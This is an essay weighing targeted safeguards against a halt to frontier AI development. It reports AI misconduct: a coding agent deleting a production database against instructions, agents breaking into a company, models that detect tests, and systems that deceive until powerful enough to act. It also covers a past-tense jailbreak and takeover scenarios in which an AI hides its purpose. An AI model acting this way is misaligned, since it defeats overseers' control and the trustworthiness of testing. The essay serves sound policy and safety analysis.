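# Closing one dangerous AI pathway or stopping frontier AI development: what the case for each must show

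## The two policies and the measures between them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building their successors. Many researchers, executives and legislators think such systems could cause a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or by acting outside human direction. Some of them would block the particular routes to harm and let development continue, while others would stop developers from building more capable general systems, whatever their intended use.

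Suppose testers find that a newly finished model has one dangerous ability. It can talk an untrained person through the hard steps of growing a pathogen. The developer could block that kind of help and sell everything else the model does. Or the developer or a government could treat the result as a warning about the next model and refuse to let anyone build it.

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic took the first course. It released one model in two forms, citing the model's powerful capabilities (Anthropic, 2026). The form for general use, Fable 5, has extra safeguards that block tasks in high-risk fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the successor, published that September, describes the same arrangement. Three weeks later two American legislators, Sanders and Casar, proposed the second course. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would pause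 all advanced AI development in the United States until a new federal agency is running and has set rules for it.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units joined by an enormous number of connections, each with an adjustable strength called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides the building of a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean a vast amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run the network over these data for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A language model is typically trained to predict the next word, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the prediction is off. The result is a base model with broad knowledge that is not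 specialised for any particular task. Developers then shape it in post-training, partly with worked examples and partly with reinforcement learning, in which they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. The whole process now costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system.

The developer decides at release who holds the weights. If it keeps them on its own servers and sells access, it can monitor requests, change the safeguards and switch the model off. Publishing the weights for download gives up these controls. Nobody can recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards on their own machines.

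Developers can also turn a model into an agent by wrapping it in software that gives it tools (a web browser, a memory, a way to run code) and lets it work through a task in many steps with little supervision. An agent's mistakes are harder to catch than a chatbot's, because the agent may have acted on them before anyone reads the output.

A single general process produces a model's abilities, and nobody writes them in one by one, so useful and dangerous ones arrive together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of systems that write working code and so also help people write malware. Developers cannot always predict which abilities a new model will have, so they often learn of a dangerous one only after they have paid to develop the model.

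The coupling is looser in some fields than in others. The same work cites research in which developers kept models from learning about biological threats by filtering the training data. Filtering can work where the danger lies in a distinct body of knowledge. It is much harder to see what developers could leave out so that a model finds software flaws for people repairing the software but not for people breaking into it.

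### Pathways, halts and loss of control

A pathway is a described sequence of steps by which an AI capability could lead to catastrophe. For example, a person with a motive might get the instructions they lack from a model, do the laboratory work and release a pathogen. Each step is a place where a rule or safeguard might act. "AI could help terrorists" is too vague to be a pathway because it identifies no such steps. A targeted measure acts on one pathway and lets the rest of AI development continue. A halt stops the development of more capable frontier AI, whatever its purpose, though people may keep using existing systems. Ordinary means are the tools societies usually use to control a technology: access limits, monitoring, repair, shutdown, liability and law enforcement.

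Loss of control is harder to define. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only for scenarios in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. It excludes a "passive" form, in which people hand so many decisions to AI that their control weakens without any system working against them.

Other definitions are much looser. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, compared those in circulation and found no consensus. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Arguably, a user had already lost the ability to reliably direct a model when a coding agent wiped a company's entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. The stricter definition excludes this incident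 because people easily regained control.

Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three degrees. "Deviation" covers harm that people can contain fairly easily, with losses below roughly $1.4 billion, a figure adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* also uses a graded scale, on which level 5 involves failed corrective measures and harm at scale. It treats gradual emergence as more likely than a sudden break.

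The stricter definition is the useful one for the argument over a halt. If an operator can restore the database and cut back the agent's permissions, ordinary means have worked, though late. But under this definition the evidence has to come from lesser failures and from tests, because by the time anyone could demonstrate a permanent loss of control, no policy would help. People will keep disputing how much that evidence proves.

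Loss of control also has conditions that measures can act on separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gives the system access and opportunity. The report judged that current systems lacked the capabilities, but it drew on evidence published before December 2025, months before OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. Stix and colleagues concentrate on deployment. An organisation can restrict where it deploys a system, which tools it connects and what it authorises the system to do, without first working out what goes on inside the model. So narrower measures can have some effect even on the pathway that people most often cite as a reason for a halt. It is less clear how much effect they would have on a far more capable system, and Stix and colleagues expect economic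 and strategic pressure to push organisations to grant wider permissions over time.

### From filters to caps on training

The narrowest measure is to filter requests. Software around the model checks what users type and what the model produces, and blocks the forbidden subject, as in Anthropic's release of Fable 5. Everyone else carries on as before. But users can sometimes get the blocked answer by rephrasing the request or splitting it into innocent-looking pieces. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers got past one kind of safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense.

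A developer can instead restrict access to the capability. In its spring 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was available to certain customers in a limited preview but not to the general public. Meanwhile, its own staff used the model heavily for coding and generating data. Restricting access therefore does much to prevent misuse by outsiders but very little to prevent a danger that arises within the developer itself.

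A ban on an activity is broader still. The usual candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human work. Stan (2026), citing CNBC in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*, reports that Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. This measure falls between the two policies. It targets one pathway, but developers may also use automated research to build their next models, so a strict ban could slow other AI development too.

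Legislators can also ban a class of system. Sanders and Casar would prohibit artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* notes the difficulty regulators would face in deciding when improvement across many abilities becomes unacceptable. They would also have to decide early, because if developers cannot reliably predict what a training run will produce, a ban that depends on measured abilities may first apply to a system that already exists. The sponsors provide for destroying such systems.

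The widest measure caps all large training runs with a compute threshold, a legal limit on the number of calculations used to train a model. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill sets the threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which the head of the new agency would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold, or deploy one that had not yet been released. Taken literally, this would do more than halt development, because it would also stop a developer from retraining a released model to fix its safeguards.

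A cap on training computation is attractive because regulators can count a run's calculations before it begins. But the count tracks danger only loosely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers now make models more capable by letting them compute for longer while answering, which a limit on training does not cover. Developers also use distillation, training a small model on a large one's outputs, to pass on much of the large model's ability with relatively little computation.

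Both policies would use much of the same machinery. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are mainly interested in a worldwide halt, but they observe that tracking chips and monitoring data centres would also serve to restrict a single dangerous activity. They distinguish restrictions on training from restrictions on post-training and on inference (running a finished model). If a dangerous model already exists, limits on training do little about it, and governments would have to control how people run it. A halt therefore does not close the pathways that existing models have opened, and anyone who wants a halt will need targeted measures as well.

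### Who stops

"Halting a programme" can mean that one company pauses. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A company can do this immediately, without a law, but its competitors can carry on, and it risks losing customers to them while it waits for more testing.

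Stopping frontier AI development can mean stopping it in one country. The Sanders–Casar pause would bind developers under American law. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking agreements abroad, but the pause would not have to wait for them. Congress has not passed the bill, and TechRadar reports that Sanders intends to revive it in January. Critics quoted by The Standard warn that slowing American development could weaken the country's competitiveness.

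Stopping frontier AI development can also mean stopping it worldwide, which is what Barnett and colleagues mean by a halt and what a proposed treaty would set up. This would prevent a rival from carrying on, provided that governments can detect cheating. Barnett and colleagues judge that most plans for a halt rely on some technology that is far from ready, such as chips that report their own location.

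An objection to one kind of stop may not apply to another. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives several reasons. One is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. This is a serious objection to an American stop but a much weaker one to a worldwide stop that holds. The dispute over a worldwide stop is then about whether it would hold. His other reasons, that AI brings great benefits and that developers can build it safely, count against any kind of stop. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that developers could not build AI safely. So part of his disagreement with Casar, who wants a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", is about evidence.

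### Three questions for every case

A case for either policy should describe the steps of the pathway in enough detail that someone could check them, but little of the literature does this. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 described the outcome concretely enough for the reviewers to estimate the economic damage, and four of those ended in human extinction.

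A proposal to close the pathway without stopping other frontier AI development has to name a measure and someone with the power to apply it. A request filter may work for a model on a company's servers, but not once the model's weights are public. It is disputed whether supporters of a halt must show that every such measure falls short (the necessity claim), but neither side can argue about whether a narrower measure is enough until someone has proposed one.

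A developer's statement that it has added safeguards is weak evidence that the closure holds. Engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concedes that nobody can yet offer a comparable assurance for AI. Tests before release predict behaviour in use poorly, and models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, so a clean result may mainly show how the model behaves when it is being tested. Developers also keep much of the relevant information to themselves. A record of capable outsiders who had full access, tried to get past the safeguards and failed would be much stronger evidence.

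## Must the case for a halt show that narrower measures fail?

The argument for a halt runs roughly as follows.

1. If developers keep building more capable frontier AI, there is a serious risk of catastrophe.
2. Governments should bring that risk down to a tolerable level if they can.
3. A halt would bring it down to that level.
4. No less restrictive measure would do so. (This is the necessity claim.)
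5. A halt would not do more harm than it prevents.

Therefore governments should halt frontier AI development.

The case for a halt must show that narrower measures would fail. A halt might work and do more good than harm, but that doesn't justify it if a few filters and laboratory controls would do the same job with much less harm. Some supporters of a halt say outright that narrower measures are not enough. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare four courses the world could take and conclude that all but one carry an unacceptable risk. The exception is "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments build the means to stop AI development and then use them.

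A different premise could also fill the gap, namely that every less restrictive policy would leave the world worse off than a halt would, counting both the remaining risk and the policy's own drawbacks. Someone who holds this comparative claim can admit that targeted measures work fairly well and doesn't have to say what level of risk is tolerable. Either claim can be true without the other. If every targeted measure leaves too much risk but a halt would do even more damage, only the necessity claim is true. Only the comparative claim is true if targeted measures bring risk down to the tolerable level but a halt would lower it much further with few added drawbacks.

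### Spelling out the pathways

*p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), an essay in the Breakthrough Journal, is the bluntest challenge to the case for a halt. People use the term p(doom) for their own rough estimate of how likely AI is to bring about an existential catastrophe, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains. The essay's two writers claim no special knowledge of AI, but they have spent much of their careers separating the real risks of climate change and nuclear power from what they regard as the environmental movement's apocalyptic versions. From that work they conclude that people should examine the actual pathways to a catastrophe and the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking estimates. In their experience, the new risks then usually turn out to resemble old ones, and the plausible remedies are closer at hand and "less sweeping" than people on either side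 of the debate suggest.

They accept that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with AI, whether or not the software is autonomous, but they object to predicting general catastrophe from strange behaviour in tests. In their account, every high-profile incident involved models that developers were deliberately pushing to their limits, much as test pilots push a prototype aircraft. They see no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercial models with reasonable safeguards. They also call the concept of misalignment incoherent, because people apply it both to models that obey, for example by helping to make a bioweapon, and to models that disobey.

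The complaint about the word has some force, but it does not apply to loss of control, which depends on whether people can regain control, not on whose wishes the system was following. The comparison with test flights is a bigger problem for the essay than the essay acknowledges. When a prototype breaks up in testing, engineers ground the design until they know why, whereas AI developers already use unreleased models for everyday work inside the company. The lesson from environmental scares only usually holds, so it is a good reason to look for a narrower remedy first, but it can't show that one exists for AI.

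Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, had already tried to spell out pathways in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They examined whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate, but not whether it would try to.

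Nuclear weapons probably would not kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, people are too dispersed for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the farmland. Pathogens seemed more dangerous. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the planet. But the team thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves once the pandemic began.

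According to the climate findings, ordinary warming would not cause extinction, because survivors could move as far as the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce each year, would make the planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise this production without international monitors noticing.

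Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. The AI would need to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating after society collapsed. The attempt would fail if the AI lacked any one of these, so each is a point where a targeted measure could act. That may make this list the most useful part of the work for the argument over a halt. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on potent greenhouse gases and better pandemic surveillance, all of which would help even if AI never became dangerous.

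The extinction standard limits what anyone can conclude from these findings. As the Breakthrough Journal essay points out, RAND's researchers ruled out the nuclear route only because there were too few warheads to kill everyone. Hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions, might still die. The essay also calls it odd that an AI could secretly take over enough industry to heat the planet but not enough to make more warheads.

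In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory sees no reason why an advanced AI would confine itself to the three methods RAND studied. It also thinks the RAND team examined events in the wrong order, because an AI could take control first and cause extinction afterwards, by any method and with no hurry. Taking control might require few deaths. In 1940 the German bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the Dutch population of nine million, and the Netherlands surrendered. Once an AI had taken control, rules on pathogens or greenhouse gases would do little good.

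The example shows that a conqueror with an air force and an army can win quickly. It is much less clear how an AI would obtain anything equivalent. The Observatory suggests that an AI could hack banks to pay people for help and manipulate beliefs through the media, but concedes that all of this is speculative. It therefore describes a possible outcome in more detail than the pathway to it. This criticism does not undermine its point about order, which matters a great deal when adding up the risks.

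### Resilience instead of restriction

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out what a society could do instead of halting development. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades because companies have to build products around each new method and then change how they work. They think both benefits and risks come mainly from deploying AI and much less from developing it. If so, a halt to development would not address the main source of risk.

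A criminal might use a model to trick a company's employee into giving up a password. Each step, such as finding personal details on social media or writing a persuasive email, is harmless alone. The model has no access to the information that would show whether the email is marketing or fraud, because that information is in the criminal's own software. Narayanan and Kapoor would therefore rely on email scanning, safer browsers and staff training, all of which work against human fraudsters too. They expect the same measures to give some protection against an AI that acts against its developer's intentions.

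They call the general strategy resilience, which they define, following the scholars Marchant and Stevens, as the capacity of a system to deal with harm. Governments would prepare before anything goes wrong so that they could limit the damage when it does. Narayanan and Kapoor divide the policies into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press;
- building knowledge and capacity, for example through research funding, transparency rules and technical expertise in government;
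- setting up early warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and defences against known risks;
- spreading AI and authority over it more widely, through open model releases, access for defenders and several competing regulators.

They describe the first three groups as "no regret" policies, which would help whatever AI turns out to be. They admit that policies in the fourth group could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously, with readiness to change course. But nobody can recall published weights, so a government that wants to keep the option of a halt can't try every measure on the list first.

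Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a halt could work. Their argument is against nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, but much of it also applies to a halt. They argue that knowledge of how to build capable models is widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to keep getting harsher. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas is less pessimistic about restraint in general. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he notes that states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had undertaken or considered. But he adds that some conditions that helped then, such as long projects with no profitable products along the way, are weak or absent in AI.

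In a follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan argue that the more "extraordinary" a policy is, the better its justification should be. A policy is more extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, especially when less restrictive alternatives exist. It is also more extraordinary if it burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, or if officials bypass normal lawmaking.

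The Sanders–Casar pause would clearly be precautionary, but it would go through Congress in the normal way. The developer's responsibility depends on the pathway. A developer that loses control of its own system is directly responsible, and restricting it looks much more like ordinary safety regulation than restricting one that only supplied the model a terrorist misused. Kapoor and Narayanan's bar is therefore higher for a halt meant to stop terrorists than for one meant to prevent loss of control.

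The follow-up also contains two admissions that weaken the case for relying on resilience. Attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption offers little protection against misuse. Governments also have a poor record of investing in resilience, which requires many agencies to legislate, spend and cooperate. A measure reduces no risk until it is funded, so supporters of targeted measures should defend what governments are likely to do, just as supporters of a halt should defend the halt that governments would enforce.

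### Proportionality and precaution

The principle of proportionality, which binds European Union regulators, is a precise version of the demand for less restrictive measures. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains the principle and applies it to the safety evaluations that the EU's AI Act requires from developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. A measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. It is suitable if it serves a legitimate aim consistently and with at least minimal effect. It is necessary if no less restrictive means would be equally effective. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

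The words "equally effective" make this test easier to pass than the necessity claim. Suppose a set of targeted measures removes most of the risk from AI and a halt would remove slightly more. The targeted measures are not equally effective, so the halt still counts as necessary, and its defenders do not have to prove that the alternatives fail. The main dispute would then be over balance, where the drawbacks of a halt count against it.

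In law, a measure is disproportionate only if its burden "clearly" outweighs its benefit, and Mougán and colleagues note that regulators have some discretion when an assessment is complex and depends on evidence. But they are discussing how much testing a regulator may demand, and a court might look harder at a measure that stops a whole industry. A halt that only Europe observed might fail at an earlier step, because it would hardly be suitable if developers elsewhere carried on.

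The precautionary principle, by contrast, makes the first premise of the argument easier to defend. In its usual form, it allows governments to act against a serious threat before scientists have settled whether the threat is real, so supporters of a halt would not need proof that a catastrophe is coming. Vermeer rejects this argument on the grounds that shutting AI down makes sense only if people don't care much about its benefits. But someone can value the benefits highly and still be willing to wait for them.

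A more serious weakness of the principle as an argument for a halt is that it supports taking some precaution without settling which one, and a halt has uncertain dangers of its own. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports building the ability to restrain AI development but still lists several dangers. International restraint could concentrate power in whoever controls AI development, and countries that hold back could lose ground to authoritarian governments. It could also create an "overhang", a backlog of progress that reaches an unprepared society all at once when the restraint ends. Maas adds that safe advanced AI might help humanity survive other catastrophic risks. A government applying the principle has to consider these possibilities too.

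Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Marchant and Stevens that precaution suits AI badly, because its risks are hard to identify before deployment. A supporter of a halt would draw the opposite conclusion, because people can't design a targeted measure for each risk if they can't identify the risks in advance.

### Adding up the remaining risk

A formula makes the comparison easier to follow. Fix a period, such as the next ten years, and let *p* be the probability that a particular pathway leads to catastrophe in that period if nobody acts on it. Let *e* be the effectiveness of the targeted measure on that pathway, meaning the share of the risk that it removes. The risk left on the pathway is then *p*(1 − *e*), and the chance of escaping a catastrophe by that route is 1 − *p*(1 − *e*). Let *u* be the risk from pathways that nobody has identified. If the pathways are independent, the chance of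 escaping all of them comes from multiplying the separate chances together. The total remaining risk *R* is whatever is left over:

R = 1 − (1 − u) × (1 − p₁(1 − e₁)) × (1 − p₂(1 − e₂)) × (1 − p₃(1 − e₃)) …

The following numbers are invented to show how the formula works. They are not estimates of any real risk.

| Source of risk | Risk without a measure | Effectiveness of the measure | Risk left |
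|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway A | 4% | 0.9 | 0.4% |
| Pathway B | 3% | 0.9 | 0.3% |
| Pathway C | 5% | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Unidentified pathways | 1% | none | 1% |

With no measures at all, *R* would be about 12.4%. With these measures, it is about 4.15%, more than half of which comes from pathway C. Raising the effectiveness of the measure on pathway C from 0.5 to 0.9 would lower *R* to about 2.2%. A perfect measure on pathway A would instead lower *R* by only about 0.4 percentage points.

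Suppose people regard 3% as tolerable. The necessity claim is then true if 0.5 is the best anyone can do on pathway C, and false if 0.9 is achievable. So a supporter of a halt need not show that all targeted measures are useless, only that one important pathway would stay half open.

A halt also leaves some risk, *H*, because existing models stay in use and some developers may cheat. If *H* is 2%, a halt reduces risk by a little over two percentage points more than the weaker set of measures, but only about 0.2 points more than the stronger set. Under the European test, the halt would count as necessary in either case, because both sets of targeted measures are less effective. But stopping an industry to remove 0.2 points of risk is much harder to justify than stopping it to remove two.

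In symbols, the comparative claim is that a halt is the better policy when (*R* − *H*) × *L* is greater than *K*, where *L* is the harm a catastrophe would do and *K* is the extra cost of the halt, including the benefits people forgo. For this to hold, *H* must be lower than *R*, unless the halt somehow costs less than the targeted measures. But *R* need not be intolerable, and better measures need not be impossible.

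*H* depends heavily on who stops. Carlsmith gives a simple model, also with invented numbers, of two countries racing to build superintelligence. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. In this model, a joint slowdown is far safer than racing, but slowing down alone while the rival rushes ahead is slightly more dangerous than winning the race. The same proposal can therefore pass or fail the comparison depending on whether other countries join it.

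*H* also depends on how people use the halt. If it only delays the same systems by ten years, much of the risk moves into the following decade, which a ten-year calculation doesn't cover. Carlsmith values restraint because safety research takes time, and he criticises plans that would shut down almost all AI development but don't address how that research would continue.

The risk from unidentified pathways affects the result more than any single measure. If *u* were 5% instead of 1%, even the stronger set of measures would leave a risk of about 6.1%. No targeted measure can lower *u*, because a targeted measure acts on a pathway that someone has described. Some general defences, such as better hospitals or early warning systems, could lower it. The most distinctive advantage of a halt is that it would also remove the part of *u* that comes from future models. The size of that part depends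 on whether dangerous capabilities are impossible to predict, a claim that supporters of a treaty rely on.

Real values for these quantities are very hard to find. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. A panel of AI forecasters puts the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 below 5%. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, calls 10% "not unreasonable" but adds that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen and colleagues, 2026) does give some of the reasoning behind its numbers. It sorts the ways humanity might survive, such as people reliably detecting and disabling dangerous systems, and bases rough estimates on them.

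Narayanan and Kapoor reject this kind of calculation. An insurer can set a price from millions of past car accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from a model of the game, but nobody has a comparable record or model for AI catastrophe. They are right that the formula's output deserves little trust, but its structure still shows which disagreements would change the decision. A dispute over *u*, or over the weakest measure, matters much more than one over whether pathway A carries 4% or 5% when the measure there is good. People can also test some of the inputs, such as how well a filter works, even if they can't measure the probability of extinction. Harford suggests that smaller, observable losses of money or life may also tell us something about the larger risks.

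### When one cause defeats every measure

One event could disable several measures at once, but the formula treats the pathways as separate. If thieves copied a model's weights, the developer could no longer filter or monitor their use of the model, or switch their copy off.

Shared failure need not change the total risk much. If all three measures work perfectly nine times out of ten and all fail together the tenth time, each is still 90% effective on average, and the total risk is about 2.1%, almost the same as when they fail separately. The formula goes badly wrong when the event that disables the measures also makes the catastrophe more likely.

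Loss of control would do that. A system that had escaped human direction might both disable the monitoring and look for a way to cause harm. This is why the Existential Risk Observatory's point about order matters. If the invented example with the stronger measures also includes a 2% chance of losing control of a system that can get round all three, and that loss leads to catastrophe half the time, *R* rises from about 2.2% to about 3.1%. Even if all three measures were perfect against everything else, *R* would still be about 2%.

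An opponent of a halt can answer, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, that loss of control is also a pathway and should have its own measures. They accept that AI will keep becoming more capable, but they think people can stop it from acquiring dangerous amounts of power. An organisation can limit each system's permissions, keep people in charge of important decisions, and refuse to trust a system with those decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones. For example, a system that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would not be allowed to run a power station.

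Outside restrictions work well against systems that fail openly. They are less reassuring if a system behaves well until it has enough power to do otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and expect AI to help people detect it. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, explicitly rejects the thesis that control is enough without alignment, meaning without also making the system's goals safe. I think the choice between the two policies depends mainly on this disagreement. If outside restrictions can hold a system much more capable than the people who set them, loss of control is one more pathway that a narrower measure can address. Otherwise, it undermines every narrower measure.

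A halt can also fail through a single cause. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a technical breakthrough that made models much cheaper to train could defeat nonproliferation at once, and that the damage would be worse if governments had neglected other defences. Resilience is less vulnerable to a single failure because many different organisations carry it out. A theft from an AI developer does not disable a hospital's disease surveillance or a bank's fraud checks. That is a reason to spread targeted measures among separate organisations and to keep them in place even during a halt.

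### Who bears the burden of proof

Opponents of a halt have a good argument that its supporters should have to prove their case. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), a reissue of an earlier essay, Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If someone announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years, people would want to see the evidence before acting. A government that restricts AI because of a forecast should likewise be able to explain the forecast to the public.

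Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns that once human extinction enters a calculation, almost any sacrifice to avoid it seems tolerable. In the condition for a halt, a large enough *L* makes even a tiny difference between *R* and *H* look decisive. But *R* and *H* are both guesses, so nobody can estimate a tiny difference between them, and it could easily have the opposite sign.

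The best reply is that developers are also imposing a risk on other people. Carlsmith argues that a company that takes a meaningful risk of killing everyone should have to show that its work is safe, in at least as much detail as a nuclear plant or an airliner requires, and that it should be illegal to go ahead until a neutral third party certifies that the company has met clear standards. On this view, the public does not have to prove the danger.

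Carlsmith also challenges anyone who accepts that, in some realistic scenarios, humanity survives only by restraining AI. If they still oppose restraint, he argues, their plan for those scenarios is to die. This challenge does not apply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could help show whether it is. Carlsmith openly sets that objection aside. But the challenge is a strong one for anyone who puts the probability of loss of control at several percent and proposes only to filter requests about pathogens.

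The Homeland Security News Wire article argues that extraordinary claims about AI need extraordinary evidence, but its historical example helps both sides. In 1942 scientists on the American atomic bomb project worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the atmosphere could dissipate it, and found that it could not. The bomb's own builders did this calculation before the first test, without waiting for outsiders to prove the danger, and they continued the rest of the project while they checked. AI developers have no equivalent calculation, and nobody has agreed which step in AI development would correspond to the first explosion.

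The burden of proof probably shouldn't fall on one side alone. Supporters of a halt can reasonably be asked to describe a dangerous pathway, name the best available measure for closing it, and explain why that measure would leave more risk than a halt. They can't be expected to produce test results that only the developers have, and if a developer won't let outsiders test a safeguard, that refusal should count against the safeguard.

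The amount of proof should also depend on how much a policy would stop and for how long. Maas thinks that even people mainly concerned with the long-term future should want to give up advanced AI permanently only in special conditions, for example if making it safe were "astronomically unlikely". A one-year pause needs much less proof, and preparing for a pause needs less still. The two sides are close on preparation. Carlsmith wants governments to start "building the brakes", so that they can restrain AI if stronger evidence arrives, and Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to be readier to change course if AI's trajectory changes. They would still disagree about the means, because restraining AI would probably require officials to monitor data centres, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to become less practical as training gets cheaper.

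## The proposed treaty to stop frontier AI development

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a treaty, article by article, for a worldwide halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The halt would last until developers could build such a system safely, possibly for decades. The researchers concede that neither government is worried enough to sign, and they describe many of their numbers as guesses.

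### What the treaty would ban and allow

The central rule is a compute threshold with a supervised band below it.

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10<sup>22</sup> | No report or approval |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | Advance report, approval by American and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Prohibited |
| Above 10<sup>23</sup>, when retraining a model older than the treaty | Prohibited |

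The treaty's ceiling is a tenth of the one in the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill, and many models already exceed it. Scher and colleagues put the number at between 50 and 100 in mid-2025. People could keep using all of these models, and developers could retrain them within the lower limit. That leaves some room to repair safeguards, whereas the Sanders–Casar bill, taken literally, leaves none.

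A ceiling does little if people can train in secret, so the draft also covers chips. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a facility declared to the coalition. Governments would have 120 days to find and register these clusters. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. Inspectors could watch the facilities with cameras and power meters, and rerun declared work to check that the owners had described it truthfully. If inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owners would have to switch them off.

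The limit of 16 H100s follows from the thresholds. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s perform 10<sup>22</sup> calculations in about a week and 10<sup>24</sup> in two years. Someone just under the limit could therefore train small models unsupervised but would take about two years to reach the ceiling.

Governments would also ban research that makes general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, lets people train them across scattered small clusters, or improves AI chips. Nobody could publish or teach work that the coalition prohibits outright. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal. Officials would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff,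 of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential.

Enforcement would start with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb data centres, including those in countries that never joined. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up its larger chip clusters and its advanced chipmaking equipment.

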